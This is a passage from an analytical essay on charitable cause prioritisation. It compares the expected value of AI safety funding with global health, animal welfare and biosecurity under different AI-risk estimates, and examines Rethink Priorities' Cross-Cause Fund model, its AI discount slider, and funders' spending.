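| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 182 | 54,600 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 147 | 44,100 |

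The cubic case represents a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction. Combining the time of perils with growth makes by far the largest difference. A second dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth.

To compare these results with bednets, suppose the project costs $100 million, which matches the earlier assumption that $1 billion removes a thousandth of the risk. Muñoz Morán values a year of the present world at 0.85 healthy years for each of 8 billion people. If risk and value stay constant, the project yields about 34 healthy years per $1,000, slightly more than bednets. With a time of perils but no growth in value, it yields about 600, which is more than work on hens yields at the low welfare range but not at the higher one. With a time of perils and quadratic growth, it yields about 12 million, more than work on hens would yield at any plausible welfare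 range.

These figures cover extinction risk from all sources, so only AI's share counts toward AI safety. They also depend on how long a project's effects last. Muñoz Morán doubts that many effects would last more than 50 years, since laws get overturned and somebody else might have done the same work a few years later.

### Does the time of perils carry too much weight?

Thorstad argues that risk would have to fall very soon and very far for the time of perils to support astronomical values, and he finds the arguments for expecting this weak. He makes a related point about cumulative risk, the total chance of extinction over a long period. A claim that a project lowers the chance of extinction over the next billion years by one in 100 million implies that humanity has at least a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long. That requires an average risk below about two in a million per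 century, yet many people who make such claims put this century's risk at 15% or more.

Thorstad also doubts that the future will hold so many people. Demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking around 2100, and he cites a projection of at most about 30 billion future people even with fairly high fertility. With 30 billion lives at stake, the break-even probability in the opening example is about 0.7%. The future population could be far larger if humanity settles other planets, but he argues that settlers would probably fill each planet before moving on. One published model favoured existential risk work only if extinction risk was below 1.3% a century. Allowing 1,000 years per planet lowered that threshold to about 0.15%.

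His opponents can reply that they don't need to be certain of the time of perils hypothesis. Muñoz Morán's quadratic case is worth 182 years, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of that case contributes about 0.18 years, some 360 times the value under constant risk and constant value. AI may also be dangerous mainly while people are learning to control it, whereas nuclear weapons remain a threat for as long as they exist. Future Matters reports that most prominent writers on existential risk, including Ord and Carl Shulman, expect risk to fall close to zero if humanity survives the next few centuries.

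This reply is reasonable, but it brings back the problem of small probabilities and enormous stakes. A donor who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% may still be relying on an unlikely outcome in the year 50,000. Someone who refuses to let unlikely futures dominate the calculation can therefore reject the astronomical values and still accept the 5% estimate.

### Grilo's objection

Vasco Grilo has a different reason for doubting that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable. Preventing extinction in the next few decades makes the very worst futures less likely, but he argues that the probability moves mainly to slightly better futures, such as one in which the last human dies a little later, and hardly at all to futures with trillions of happy people. Most of the expected value of the future comes from those very good outcomes, so preventing extinction would barely change that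 value.

He compares this to a pen missing from a desk. It is much more likely to be elsewhere in the house than on Mars, and nobody should spread the probability evenly over everywhere it could have gone. He also asks for an example of a project whose measured effect on welfare has lasted more than a few centuries.

One reply uses a hypothetical new 1% risk of the universe ending immediately, with everything else unchanged. Adding this risk lowers the expected value of the future by 1%, so removing it must raise the value by 1%, and part of that gain comes from the very best futures. Grilo agrees with the arithmetic but thinks removing such a risk would be practically impossible. Another reply uses the example of medical care at birth. Birth takes up a tiny fraction of a life, but preventing a death then can add decades to life expectancy because most babies who survive go on to live normal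 lives.

The examples show that a short intervention can have a long effect when the danger is brief, but they can't show that AI is such a danger. Grilo is wrong if humanity would probably be safe after AI, but roughly right if AI is one of many threats and another would soon kill everyone anyway. Preventing an AI catastrophe would then be worth little, for the same reason that prevention is worth so little when Ord's *R* is high.

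His mathematical illustration is weaker than the general argument. He supposes that the change in the probability of a future containing *v* lives is proportional to *e*<sup>−*v*</sup>. For 1,000 lives, that factor is already about 10<sup>−434</sup>. Taken literally, this means that preventing extinction hardly raises the chance of even a thousand more people living, which nobody believes. A much slower decline would be more plausible but could leave plenty of value in the long term.

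Accepting Grilo's argument lowers *L* but not *p*. The donor would go back to counting only a few generations, roughly as Duffy does, and an AI risk of several percent can then still put AI safety ahead of bednets.

### Which cause leads at each level of AI risk

The next table uses Duffy's estimates and assumes that $1 billion removes a thousandth of a risk. For pandemics, it uses the 3% existential risk over the next century that Shulman and Thornley take from Ord. The last column multiplies the stakes of a catastrophe by 100, as a donor who gives some weight to a longer future might. All figures are DALY equivalents per $1,000.

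| Cause | Next few generations | Stakes 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, risk of 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety, risk of 0.1% | 1.2 | 120 |
| AI safety, risk of 1% | 12 | 1,200 |
| AI safety, risk of 10% | 120 | 12,000 |
| Pandemic prevention, risk of 3% | 35 | 3,500 |
| Bednets | 19 | 19 |
| Hens, low welfare range | 73 | 73 |
| Hens, higher welfare range | 1,132 | 1,132 |

Giving AI existential risk zero weight puts AI safety last whatever the stakes, but it doesn't necessarily put bednets first. If only the next few generations count, hen welfare ranks first even at the low welfare range. Under the same assumption, a donor who counts only people would narrowly favour pandemic prevention, but would switch to bednets if the pandemic risk were below 1.6%. With larger stakes, pandemic prevention ranks first. So a donor who dismisses AI risk but still places a large value on the future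 has a reason to move the money to preventing another catastrophe rather than to bednets.

At a risk of 0.1%, the same causes lead in both columns as at zero. AI safety would need stakes, or an effect per dollar, about 16 times as large to match bednets over the next few generations. With stakes 100 times as large, it passes bednets and hens at the low range but stays far behind pandemic prevention. Larger stakes can't close that gap because they raise the value of both causes equally. Closing it would take 30 times as much progress per dollar on AI as on pandemics.

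At 1%, the leaders are still the same, but AI safety is close behind bednets in the first column and would overtake them if $1 billion removed twice as large a share of the risk. In the second column, AI safety is about level with hens at the higher range, and almost any adjustment could reverse their order. AI safety would overtake pandemic prevention if $1 billion removed more than three times as large a share of the AI risk.

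At 10%, AI safety finally leads, beating bednets by about six to one and hens at the low welfare range by 1.6 to one. At the higher welfare range, hens still beat AI safety by almost ten to one if only the next few generations count, so the welfare range alone can reverse the result. With the larger stakes, AI safety leads everything in the table. A donor could still prefer hens or bednets if they strongly want to make a difference or think the safety work is nearly as likely to do harm as good.

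## How a 2026 donor model weighs AI risk

Each figure in that ranking is based on one view of animals, one view of the future and one attitude to risk, but most donors are unsure about all of these. On 20 May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a model that divides a budget between several such views. The organisation uses it to run the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and passes them to specialist funds. Anyone can try other assumptions in a public version, the Donor Compass. Rethink Priorities distributed more than $700,000 in its first round of grants.

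*Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* lists eight funds that can receive money. GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund work on global health. The EA Animal Welfare Fund and two funds run by the Navigation Fund help animals. The other three try to prevent catastrophes. Sentinel Bio pays for biosecurity, and Longview Philanthropy has one fund for nuclear weapons policy and another for AI safety.

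### From simulations to a score

Staff run thousands to millions of simulations of what each fund would achieve with extra money. They count the results in units that suit the work, such as years of human life saved or years of chicken suffering averted. At launch they summarised each fund's simulations in a grid of six time periods by eight risk profiles. The periods run from the first five years to everything after year 500. One risk profile is the plain average of the simulations, and others give less weight to the best results or more weight to harm.

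Moral judgements come in afterwards, through worldviews. A worldview in this model is a bundle of moral weights, time weights, risk attitude and empirical beliefs, and it has a credence. The launch version used 14 of them. A fund's score under one worldview is

score = Σ<sub>*e*</sub> *m<sub>e</sub>* × Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (*v<sub>e,t</sub>* × *k<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *v<sub>e,t</sub>* is the size of effect *e* in period *t* under the chosen risk profile, *k<sub>t</sub>* is the weight on that period, and *m<sub>e</sub>* is the moral weight of the effect.

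In a worked example based on data from 31 March 2026, Rethink Priorities starts with a single worldview that counts only humans and is neutral about risk. The weights for the six successive time periods are 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.10. GiveWell's life-saving effect is 11,706 in the first period, then 910, 325 and 65, with nothing after year 100. The weighted sum is about 12,900. Reduced disability and higher incomes bring GiveWell's total to 20,024.

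Sentinel Bio scores 1.12 × 10<sup>31</sup>. Nearly all of that comes from the period after year 500, because preventing extinction would allow an enormous number of future lives, and the score remains very large even with a weight of 0.10. If the budget is $10 million, the model gives all of it to Sentinel Bio.

With $100 million, diminishing returns begin to matter. The model allocates the money in steps of $10 million and lowers a fund's score each time that fund receives money, on the assumption that the best opportunities get funded first. After one step, the nuclear fund scores slightly higher than Sentinel Bio. The remaining steps roughly alternate between the two, and the final split is 60% for biosecurity and 40% for nuclear work.

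The AI fund gets nothing, even though this worldview values the far future and accepts long shots. The AI fund's score is 1.10 × 10<sup>30</sup>, far above GiveWell's but only a tenth of Sentinel Bio's, so it would receive money only after the leading funds' returns had fallen tenfold.

### When the best outcomes count for less

The example then changes only the risk profile. An "upside sceptical" profile gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile and rapidly falling weight to better ones. An outcome at the 99th percentile gets 1% of its normal weight, and one at the 99.9th gets none. GiveWell's score hardly changes, at 19,796. The scores of all three catastrophe funds fall below zero, so GiveWell receives the whole $10 million.

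The AI fund falls furthest, to −2.71 × 10<sup>31</sup>, about 50 times as far below zero as the other two. Given the two published scores and the way the profile rescales its weights, the best few percent of simulations must add about 2.8 × 10<sup>31</sup> to the fund's risk-neutral score, while all the others together subtract about 2.7 × 10<sup>31</sup>. These nearly cancel, so the positive score would fall to zero if the best outcomes were worth 4% less. Sentinel Bio's score is much less fragile, because its harms offset only about 4% of its gains.

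Someone who thinks the danger from AI is a thousand times smaller should shrink the possible gains and harms from safety work by about the same factor, which does not change the sign of the score. But a slightly higher chance that the work backfires can reverse the sign. The AI fund's place in this model therefore depends at least as much on *r*, the share of the risk that money removes, as on *p*.

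### Combining worldviews that disagree

Suppose a donor has 80% credence in the upside-sceptical worldview and 20% in the risk-neutral one. One way to combine them is to divide the money in proportion to the credences, which gives GiveWell $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million.

Another method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages each fund's scores across the worldviews, weighted by credence, and gives the money to the fund with the highest average. Sentinel Bio's average is 0.2 × 1.12 × 10<sup>31</sup> − 0.8 × 5.18 × 10<sup>29</sup>, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup>, so it gets all $10 million. On these scores, a credence above about 4.5% in the risk-neutral worldview is enough to override the sceptical one. But the AI fund's average would stay below zero until that credence passed 96%.

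Bargaining methods prevent a worldview from winning just because its scores are enormous. In a standard Nash bargain, the parties choose the split that maximises the product of their gains. Multiplying all of one party's scores by a trillion doesn't change the chosen split. Rethink Priorities gives priority to bargaining methods for this reason, but it doesn't rely on any single method. The launch model used nine methods, each with its own credence, and took a weighted average of the splits they recommended.

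The last example in the walkthrough includes animal welfare. It assigns 45% credence to the risk-neutral human worldview, 40% to an upside-sceptical one that values animals, and 15% to an upside-sceptical one that doesn't. Dividing $100 million in proportion to these credences sends $40 million to animal welfare, $27 million to biosecurity, $18 million to nuclear work and $15 million to GiveWell. AI safety receives nothing in this allocation or the walkthrough's other six.

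### The split for real donations

The fund's recommendation comes from 14 worldviews and different settings, so it may not resemble those examples. Rethink Priorities last revised the launch split on 18 May 2026. The split gave 46% to animal welfare, including 13% to the EA Animal Welfare Fund, according to commenters on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*. Another commenter objected that animals were getting 2.5 times as much as human welfare. That ratio would put global health at about 18% and leave about 36% for catastrophic risks. The commenter seems to have read the 36% as money for AI, but it also has to cover biosecurity and nuclear work.

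Animals receive a large share because so many can plausibly suffer, helping each one costs little, and the effects are easier to observe than those of preventing catastrophes. Rethink Priorities argues against putting everything into AI safety because much of the work is speculative, and even a little risk aversion or doubt about the far future favours spreading the money. It publishes exact figures because somebody has to decide where each dollar goes, but it warns donors not to treat the split as correct to the nearest percent.

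### A slider that is easy to misread

One of the four main questions in the short version of the Donor Compass is "How much priority should reducing existential risk from AI receive over other causes?" Users answer with a slider from 0% to 100%, which sets the AI discount. A setting of 0% changes nothing, and 100% leaves only AI work with any value.

The commenter who warned that people might read 0% as placing no value on reducing AI risk had tried the quiz with a colleague, and the question confused them both. Even with the explanation under it, the commenter couldn't tell what 20% or 50% would mean.

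In the launch model, a discount of *d* multiplies the score of every fund except the AI fund by 1 − *d*. This raises the AI fund's score relative to the others by a factor of 1 / (1 − *d*), which is 1.25 at a 20% discount, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* suggests setting the discount equal to the probability of a near-term AI catastrophe, so a person who thinks that probability is 10% would choose a 10% discount.

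Someone who is certain that AI is harmless should therefore choose 0%, which stops AI risk from lowering the value of bednets. They probably also want the AI fund to score lower, but it keeps the score that Rethink Priorities gave it, which assumes a real danger for the fund to reduce.

### Where the 40% came from, and why 90% changes so little

The default discount was 40%. Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, explained in the comments that he had informally asked several people who work on cause prioritisation or AI, some of them at AI companies, and combined their answers with his own judgement. He called the result an approximation and said he would like to replace it with something better, perhaps a formal survey or a structured expert panel.

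Davis intended the 40% to include the chance that AI makes other charities' work ineffective or unnecessary, as well as the chance of extinction, so it would be wrong to quote it as Rethink Priorities' estimate of existential risk.

One commenter thought 46% was too much for animal welfare when AI was advancing so quickly. Davis replied that a higher discount wouldn't change that share much. He said raising the discount to 90% gives AI safety only a little more and reduces the total for catastrophic risks. He thought the total probably fell because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work.

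The walkthrough's scores help explain why the discount has so little effect. The table applies the discount to the two human-only worldviews, and its figures for 40% and 90% come from multiplying the published scores.

| Fund | Risk-neutral, no discount | Risk-neutral, 40% | Risk-neutral, 90% | Upside-sceptical, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 6.72 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 1.12 × 10<sup>30</sup> | −5.18 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
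| Nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 6.66 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 1.11 × 10<sup>30</sup> | −5.21 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 1.10 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 1.10 × 10<sup>30</sup> | −2.71 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 12,014 | 2,002 | 1,980 |

Under the risk-neutral worldview, the AI fund beats GiveWell at any discount, so its competitors are biosecurity and nuclear work. Discounting those two by 40% leaves both about six times as good as AI safety. At 90% they lead by less than 2%, and at 91% the AI fund ranks first. With a large enough budget, the AI fund would start to receive money at 90%, once funding had lowered the returns of the other two. If this were the only worldview, moving from 40% to 90% could therefore noticeably change the allocation.

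Under the upside-sceptical worldview, which rejects long shots, the AI fund has a negative score, so discounting the other funds can't move it ahead of them. A 90% discount leaves GiveWell with a score of 1,980. A 100% discount would reduce every other fund to zero, which is still higher than the AI fund's score.

The discount also cuts the other funds, including hens, bednets and biosecurity, by the same percentage, so under any one worldview their order doesn't change and a fund that was twice as good as another stays twice as good. Davis's explanation for the lower catastrophe total therefore seems incomplete, because an equal cut can't by itself make biosecurity fall relative to hens. That fall must arise when the model combines worldviews and applies diminishing returns. Davis did mention that these interact, but nobody has published a breakdown that shows how.

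He also expected that later versions might treat biosecurity and nuclear work differently from other causes. For example, an AI catastrophe might involve an engineered pathogen, in which case a stock of protective equipment would also be useful against AI. By November 2026, Rethink Priorities had adopted a separate AI multiplier for each fund, which makes such differences possible. It had also reduced the nine methods of combining worldviews to six. In the Cross-Cause Fund, the AI multipliers are now the same under every worldview.

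### Where to enter disbelief in AI risk

A sceptic can enter a low *p* most directly in the AI fund's estimated effect, since the discount is the wrong place for it. If AI can't cause a catastrophe, the fund can't prevent one, so its score for preventing catastrophes should be zero under every worldview. This doesn't change the allocations in the walkthrough, because the AI fund receives no money in any of the seven. Those examples already give AI risk a near-zero weight in the sense used earlier, although the fund's score under the risk-neutral worldview is astronomical.

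For real donations, removing the AI fund's effect would free whatever share it receives. Where that money would go depends partly on the sceptic's beliefs about the other dangers. Rethink Priorities divides a total extinction risk between AI, biological and nuclear causes, and warns that small changes in these shares can move a significant part of the allocation. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes up 60% of the total, pandemics 30% and nuclear war 10%. A sceptic who simply disbelieves in AI risk would remove AI's share and let the total fall, which leaves the pandemic risk unchanged. A sceptic who removes AI's share but keeps the same total, scaling up the other two in proportion, must also believe that the pandemic risk is 2.5 times higher.

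Rethink Priorities says on the homepage of its *Cross-Cause Fund* that it is less confident in how it splits money among the three catastrophe funds than in the rest of the allocation. A donor who disagrees about AI risk therefore has good reason to question that split first.

A second option is to give no weight to the distant future. Laura Duffy, who worked on the model, suggested that people who distrust long-range estimates use the Donor Compass's advanced mode to set the weights on years 100 to 500 and on all later years to zero. GiveWell's life-saving effect doesn't change, because all of it comes in the first 100 years. The catastrophe funds lose the part that made their scores astronomical. The walkthrough has no example with these settings, so it doesn't show which fund would lead.

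The weight has to be effectively zero to have that effect. On the walkthrough's risk-neutral figures, Sentinel Bio would still beat GiveWell if the weight on the years after 500 were one in a billion. That would change only when the weight fell to about 2 × 10<sup>−28</sup>, which is more precise than anyone's opinion on the matter. The setting also removes the long-term value of preventing pandemics and nuclear war, so it is a poor way to express doubts about AI alone.

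The November methodology has separate factors for two reasons to ignore a time period. One is for effects that fade or a future that turns out smaller than expected. The other is for cluelessness about whether the effects are good or bad. A donor can now record which of these doubts they have, but neither is about whether AI is dangerous.

The remaining option is to change the credences. According to Duffy, five of the 14 launch worldviews gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away, and together they had 30% of the credence. If the model simply divided its $200 million budget in proportion to credence, these five would direct $60 million. A sceptic would raise the 30%, or set the credence in the other nine worldviews to zero. Setting the credence in the five to zero would move their $60 million to worldviews that count the far future, the opposite of what most sceptics want.

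The two-worldview example shows how much money this kind of change can move. If the money is divided in proportion to credence, setting the risk-neutral worldview's 20% to zero moves $2 million from Sentinel Bio to GiveWell, and setting the sceptical worldview's 80% to zero moves $8 million the other way. These figures don't carry over to the real fund, because the two worldviews differ in their attitude to long shots, not in their time horizon.

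Rethink Priorities promised a detailed sensitivity analysis in May and was still preparing it in November. Until it appears, Davis's account of the 90% discount is the main public evidence of how the real allocation responds to beliefs about AI, and his account concerns an input that doesn't change *p*.

### Who chose the numbers

Nick Laing, a commenter on the launch post, worried that the researchers' backgrounds might have influenced the result. He had asked the AI model Claude to rank their interests and earlier work, and on that basis wrote that half had been strong advocates for animal welfare and none seemed to have a special interest in global health. He thought a more balanced team would have been better for a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions.

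Davis replied that Laing had named the wrong people. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and Davis had started a global health charity. Laing answered that he had taken the names from the organisation's website. His mistake was understandable, since Rethink Priorities says the project team comes mostly from two departments, including the Worldview Investigations Team, which he had looked up.

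Davis accepted that no organisation in effective altruism, including his own, is unbiased on this question. He argued that publishing the inputs is the best protection, because critics can point to a number they think is wrong. He added that staff often can't predict how an input will affect the final split, which makes it harder to bias the result on purpose. Laing still thought it was fair to discuss the team's make-up, particularly because no other group was doing comparable work.

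The 40% discount rests on a few conversations and one person's judgement, but if Davis is right that even a 90% discount makes little difference, a bias in that number can't have affected the results much. The estimated effects of the catastrophe funds deserve more suspicion, as does the choice to start reducing the weight of good outcomes at the 97.5th percentile. Rethink Priorities calls that threshold a judgement call and acknowledges that another one would have given different results. When a fund's gains and harms almost cancel, the choice of threshold can make it look like either the best use of money or the worst.

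Vasco Grilo tested Davis's advice by asking how many hens a dollar of cage-free campaigning helps. Duffy's reply, under the post in which Rethink Priorities announced its first grants, showed how much guesswork can go into an ordinary-looking input. She had started with an outside evaluator's estimate of 2 to 44 hens per dollar for a charity called The Humane League, and a figure of 2 implied by the charity's own report. She multiplied the charity's figure by 6 to 15 to account for campaigns making reforms happen sooner. She then cut the result by 70%, which she described as a rough guess, because new money probably achieves less than past spending.

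Averaging the two sources gave 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. The published document gave the upper end as 22, which Duffy corrected after a question from Grilo. Hen campaigns have years of results to check, but the top of the range is still about eight times the bottom. The AI fund's estimate has no comparable record to support it.

Rethink Priorities has received grants from the organisations behind six of the eight funds, and GiveWell has paid it for research. One of its staff members advises the EA Animal Welfare Fund but takes no part in the fund's decisions about Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities discloses all of this and says it makes its own estimates of every fund. These ties cover all three groups of causes, so they don't clearly favour AI safety, but they might discourage Rethink Priorities from judging any of the causes harshly.

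## What AI still changes if extinction is left out

A donor who is certain that AI will never kill everyone can still have good reason to discount other causes. The Donor Compass applies a 40% discount by default. Marcus Davis meant this to cover both extinction and the possibility that AI makes other charities' work unnecessary, so ruling out extinction removes only part of it. AI might change how much good a donation made today does by leading to a cheap cure for malaria, for example, or by helping a meat company fit more hens into a shed.

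### Working out a discount for obsolescence

Suppose a health programme would do the same amount of good in each of the next 20 years. If AI makes it obsolete after year 10, it loses half its value. If there is only a 50% chance of that, it loses a quarter of its value in expectation. More generally,

AI discount = *q* × *s* × *h*

where *q* is the chance that AI affects the programme, *s* is the share of the benefits that would come after that point, and *h* is the fraction of those later benefits that AI removes. When AI ends the benefits altogether, *h* is 1. If AI has the same 50% chance of affecting the programme after year 10 but reduces the later benefits by only 30%, the discount is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 7.5%.

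Short programmes lose much less than long ones. With a 5% chance of becoming obsolete at the end of each year, a 20-year programme loses about 36% of its expected value and a five-year programme about 10%.

AI could also make a programme more effective, for example by finding the villages where bednets would save the most lives. If there is a 25% chance that AI makes the 20-year programme obsolete after year 10, and a 25% chance that it doubles the benefits from then on, the expected loss and gain cancel out. The right discount for AI is then zero, even though there is a 50% chance that AI changes the programme dramatically.

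Obsolescence also removes fewer benefits than extinction does. If a bednet saves a child this year and AI leads to a malaria cure in ten years, the child goes on living, and the cure only makes later nets unnecessary. Extinction in ten years would end the child's life too. A model that counts each year of life in the year it is lived would therefore undervalue the net if it applied an obsolescence discount to all benefits after year 10.

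### Do short timelines make other causes useless?

People with short AI timelines expect AI to match or surpass humans at most work within a few years. Clatterbuck and her colleagues at Rethink Priorities argued that this would not make work in other causes useless or nearly useless, and that people should assess projects individually, both inside and outside AI.

Even if well-behaved AI eventually solves disease, poverty and factory farming, as optimists expect, existing programmes can do good before then. Bednets, for example, would save many children even if AI eradicated malaria in five years. Having a treatment is also not enough if patients can't get it. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that around $50 million of its grants in the first half of 2026 addressed needs created by foreign aid cuts, including HIV treatment and malaria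 prevention. Doctors already know how to treat HIV, but these patients lack money and political support, which better science may not provide.

Unlike malaria, factory farming has defenders, and meat companies will use AI too. One commenter suggested that AI could design a cheap way to make meat without animals, and that companies might then build enough factories within a couple of years. Clatterbuck agreed that building the factories was not a major obstacle, but thought social and legal barriers might stop people from switching. She was quite uncertain what would happen if the alternatives became far cheaper before most people accepted them, since low prices might change attitudes quickly.

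Pessimists also conclude that other causes matter little, because they expect AI to kill everyone. A donor who gives extinction zero weight can ignore this argument. Even a 10% chance of extinction would leave other causes with 90% of their value.

Other people recommend saving the money until it is clear what AI has changed. But predictions of upheaval can be badly wrong. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism, or a world government holding all the major weapons. Waiting also harms charities, which lose staff and expertise when they have no money. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, argues in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them today than in two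 years.

The arguments for neglecting other causes also apply to AI work. AI may soon do safety research better than people can, and rules written for today's systems may not suit later ones.

Another commenter thought the main case for AI work was that it matters more than other causes, whether or not AI makes those causes useless. A donor who gives extinction zero weight has already rejected much of that case, but still has to choose the discount *d* for other causes.

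Clatterbuck accepts that AI could "take chunks out of the expected value of lots of projects", but she rejects cutting the value of all other work by a flat amount, such as 50%, because AI can also make a problem worse or raise the stakes of decisions people make now. For example, if AI would lead to a new technology that makes factory farming crueller, a campaign to ban that technology becomes more valuable.

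Her other example is making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons. This does only modest good while most would-be attackers don't know how to make a weapon, but AI could give them that knowledge. Suppose the restrictions stop half of the attackers who know how. If 1% of would-be attackers know how, the restrictions stop 0.5% of all would-be attackers. If AI raises the share who know how to 20%, the restrictions stop 10%, which makes them 20 times as useful.

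A donor who adjusts for AI case by case should therefore ask how soon a project's benefits will arrive and what obstacles it faces. AI may well supply missing knowledge, but it is less likely to overcome political opposition, especially when the opponents also have AI.

### Reasons for AI work that survive the zero

AI could let a small group seize power and keep it, because a ruler with automated surveillance and weapons would need far fewer people to cooperate. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) announced that the organisation had added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list. 80,000 Hours describes this as a completely new field with only a handful of people working on it.

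A permanent worldwide dictatorship can be an existential catastrophe. A donor who enters *p* = 0 because they think AI won't kill everyone is therefore also ruling out, perhaps without meaning to, any chance that AI makes such a dictatorship possible.

The loss would usually be smaller than the loss from extinction. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a permanent dictatorship that makes everyone's life 20% less valuable. That is as bad as a 0.2% chance of extinction, or worse if the regime also stops humanity from growing or settling other planets.

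Preventing a dictatorship may take different work from keeping AI under control. Research that makes AI reliably obey its owner does nothing to stop an owner who wants to be a dictator, and might help them. A donor who cares mainly about concentration of power might prefer to fund legal limits on who can use the most capable systems.

Criminals and governments could also misuse AI in ways that kill many people without threatening humanity's future. Covid most likely killed over 20 million people, according to 80,000 Hours. If AI added one percentage point to the chance of a pandemic that deadly next year, expected deaths would rise by about 200,000. The health charity in the earlier example would save that many lives with $1 billion, so a $1 billion safeguard that removed the added risk for a year would do about as much good.

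*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) estimates how much existential risk comes from something other than people losing control of AI. It assumes that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, arrives by 2070, and puts the total risk at 11.7%. Loss of control contributes 5.7 percentage points, and the other 6.0 come from dangers such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely or more severe.

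The near-even split is only a rough guess. Only the 26% chance of any AI-related catastrophe, recoverable or not, comes from public forecasts and a model of AI timelines. The researchers used their own judgements about 16 scenarios to estimate that about 45% of such catastrophes would be unrecoverable, which gives the 11.7%. They used the same judgements to divide that total between the two sources. The 6.0 points also include some extinction risk, so leaving out extinction would lower them. Still, a donor who dismisses AI risk because they don't believe in rogue AI has given no reason to dismiss that half of the estimate.

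AI that serves people perfectly could still be bad for animals, since most people buy meat from factory farms. 80,000 Hours says that about a trillion animals die in these farms each year, while charities working to end factory farming receive only about $400 million. If there is a one-in-five chance that safe AI leaves animals worse off, research on keeping AI under human control does not reduce that risk, but teaching AI systems to take animals' interests into account might.

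AI systems might also have welfare. If they can suffer, people could create and mistreat them in enormous numbers. A 1% chance that a billion similar systems can suffer gives an expected 10 million systems that can suffer, although the true number would probably be close to either zero or a billion. Donors would need something like a welfare range for these systems to compare them with people or hens, and nobody yet has a good way to estimate it.

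Whether these dangers count as existential risks depends on how long the harm lasts and what a person includes in humanity's potential.

| Danger | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|
| Permanent worldwide dictatorship | Yes, if it destroys most of humanity's potential |
| People permanently losing control to AI but surviving | Yes, if it destroys most of humanity's potential |
| AI-assisted attack or pandemic | Only if civilisation never recovers |
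| Permanent, vast expansion of factory farming | Only if humanity's potential includes how it treats animals |
| Permanent mass suffering of AI systems | Only if humanity's potential includes how it treats AI |

80,000 Hours includes the "lock-in of a worse future" in its definition of existential risk, which makes it easier to count harm to animals and AI systems. A donor who wants to exclude only extinction should estimate the other dangers separately, because giving all AI risk a weight of zero excludes them too.

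### Where the money would go instead

A donor who drops AI safety but cares about the far future still has a strong reason to fund biosecurity and nuclear safety. For a donor who doesn't care about the far future, the choice between health and animal work depends mostly on how much weight they give animals.

80,000 Hours says that if it gave up its views on AI, existential risk, future generations and uncertain projects, it would rank factory farming and global health higher. If it also thought that animals didn't matter, global health might come first. But if it cared only about people alive today and still expected transformative AI as soon as 2030, AI and biological risks would plausibly stay at the top.

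The case for biosecurity partly depends on AI, because AI may make biological weapons easier to build. Donors who give AI existential risk little weight because they doubt that AI will become very capable should also lower their estimate of biosecurity's value a little. They have no reason to do so if they expect capable AI but don't think it will act against people.

Large funders also need to consider diminishing returns. Philanthropists spend about $1 billion a year on pandemic prevention, according to 80,000 Hours, so moving $1 billion there from AI would double the total. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, the last dollar moved would do half as much good as the first. Some of the money might do more good in global health or animal welfare. Clatterbuck warns that if a funder fixes one budget for all existential risks, more money for AI means less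 for the other risks, and vice versa.

### What funders and advisers do now

Coefficient Giving is rapidly increasing its spending on both AI and biosecurity.

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

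Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so this AI work received at most about 35% of that. The chief executive writes that he was initially sceptical that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that he kept half-expecting AI progress to slow down, but it did not.

Funding for global health is growing too. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving has raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion. With more money to spend, GiveWell has lowered the minimum cost-effectiveness of the programmes it funds from eight times its benchmark to six.

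If the next health dollar does 25% less good as a result, the break-even AI risk in the earlier example falls from 2.5% to about 1.9%. But AI safety also has more money, and if its next dollar does half as much good as before, the break-even risk rises to about 3.8%.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund concentrates much more heavily on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that the fund's total for the year was $34 million, with 86% for AI and 7% for biosecurity.

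Totals for the whole movement are less reliable. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, at first found that funding was falling and that AI was displacing global health, then withdrew some of these conclusions after adding missing sources. A commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

80,000 Hours ranked loss of control over AI as the top problem in March 2026, followed by AI-enabled power grabs and catastrophic pandemics. The welfare of digital minds and the gradual loss of human control came next, with factory farming and global health further down. Since April 2025 the organisation has focused on advanced AI and stopped actively investigating unrelated problems, so its views on health and animals rely mainly on older research.

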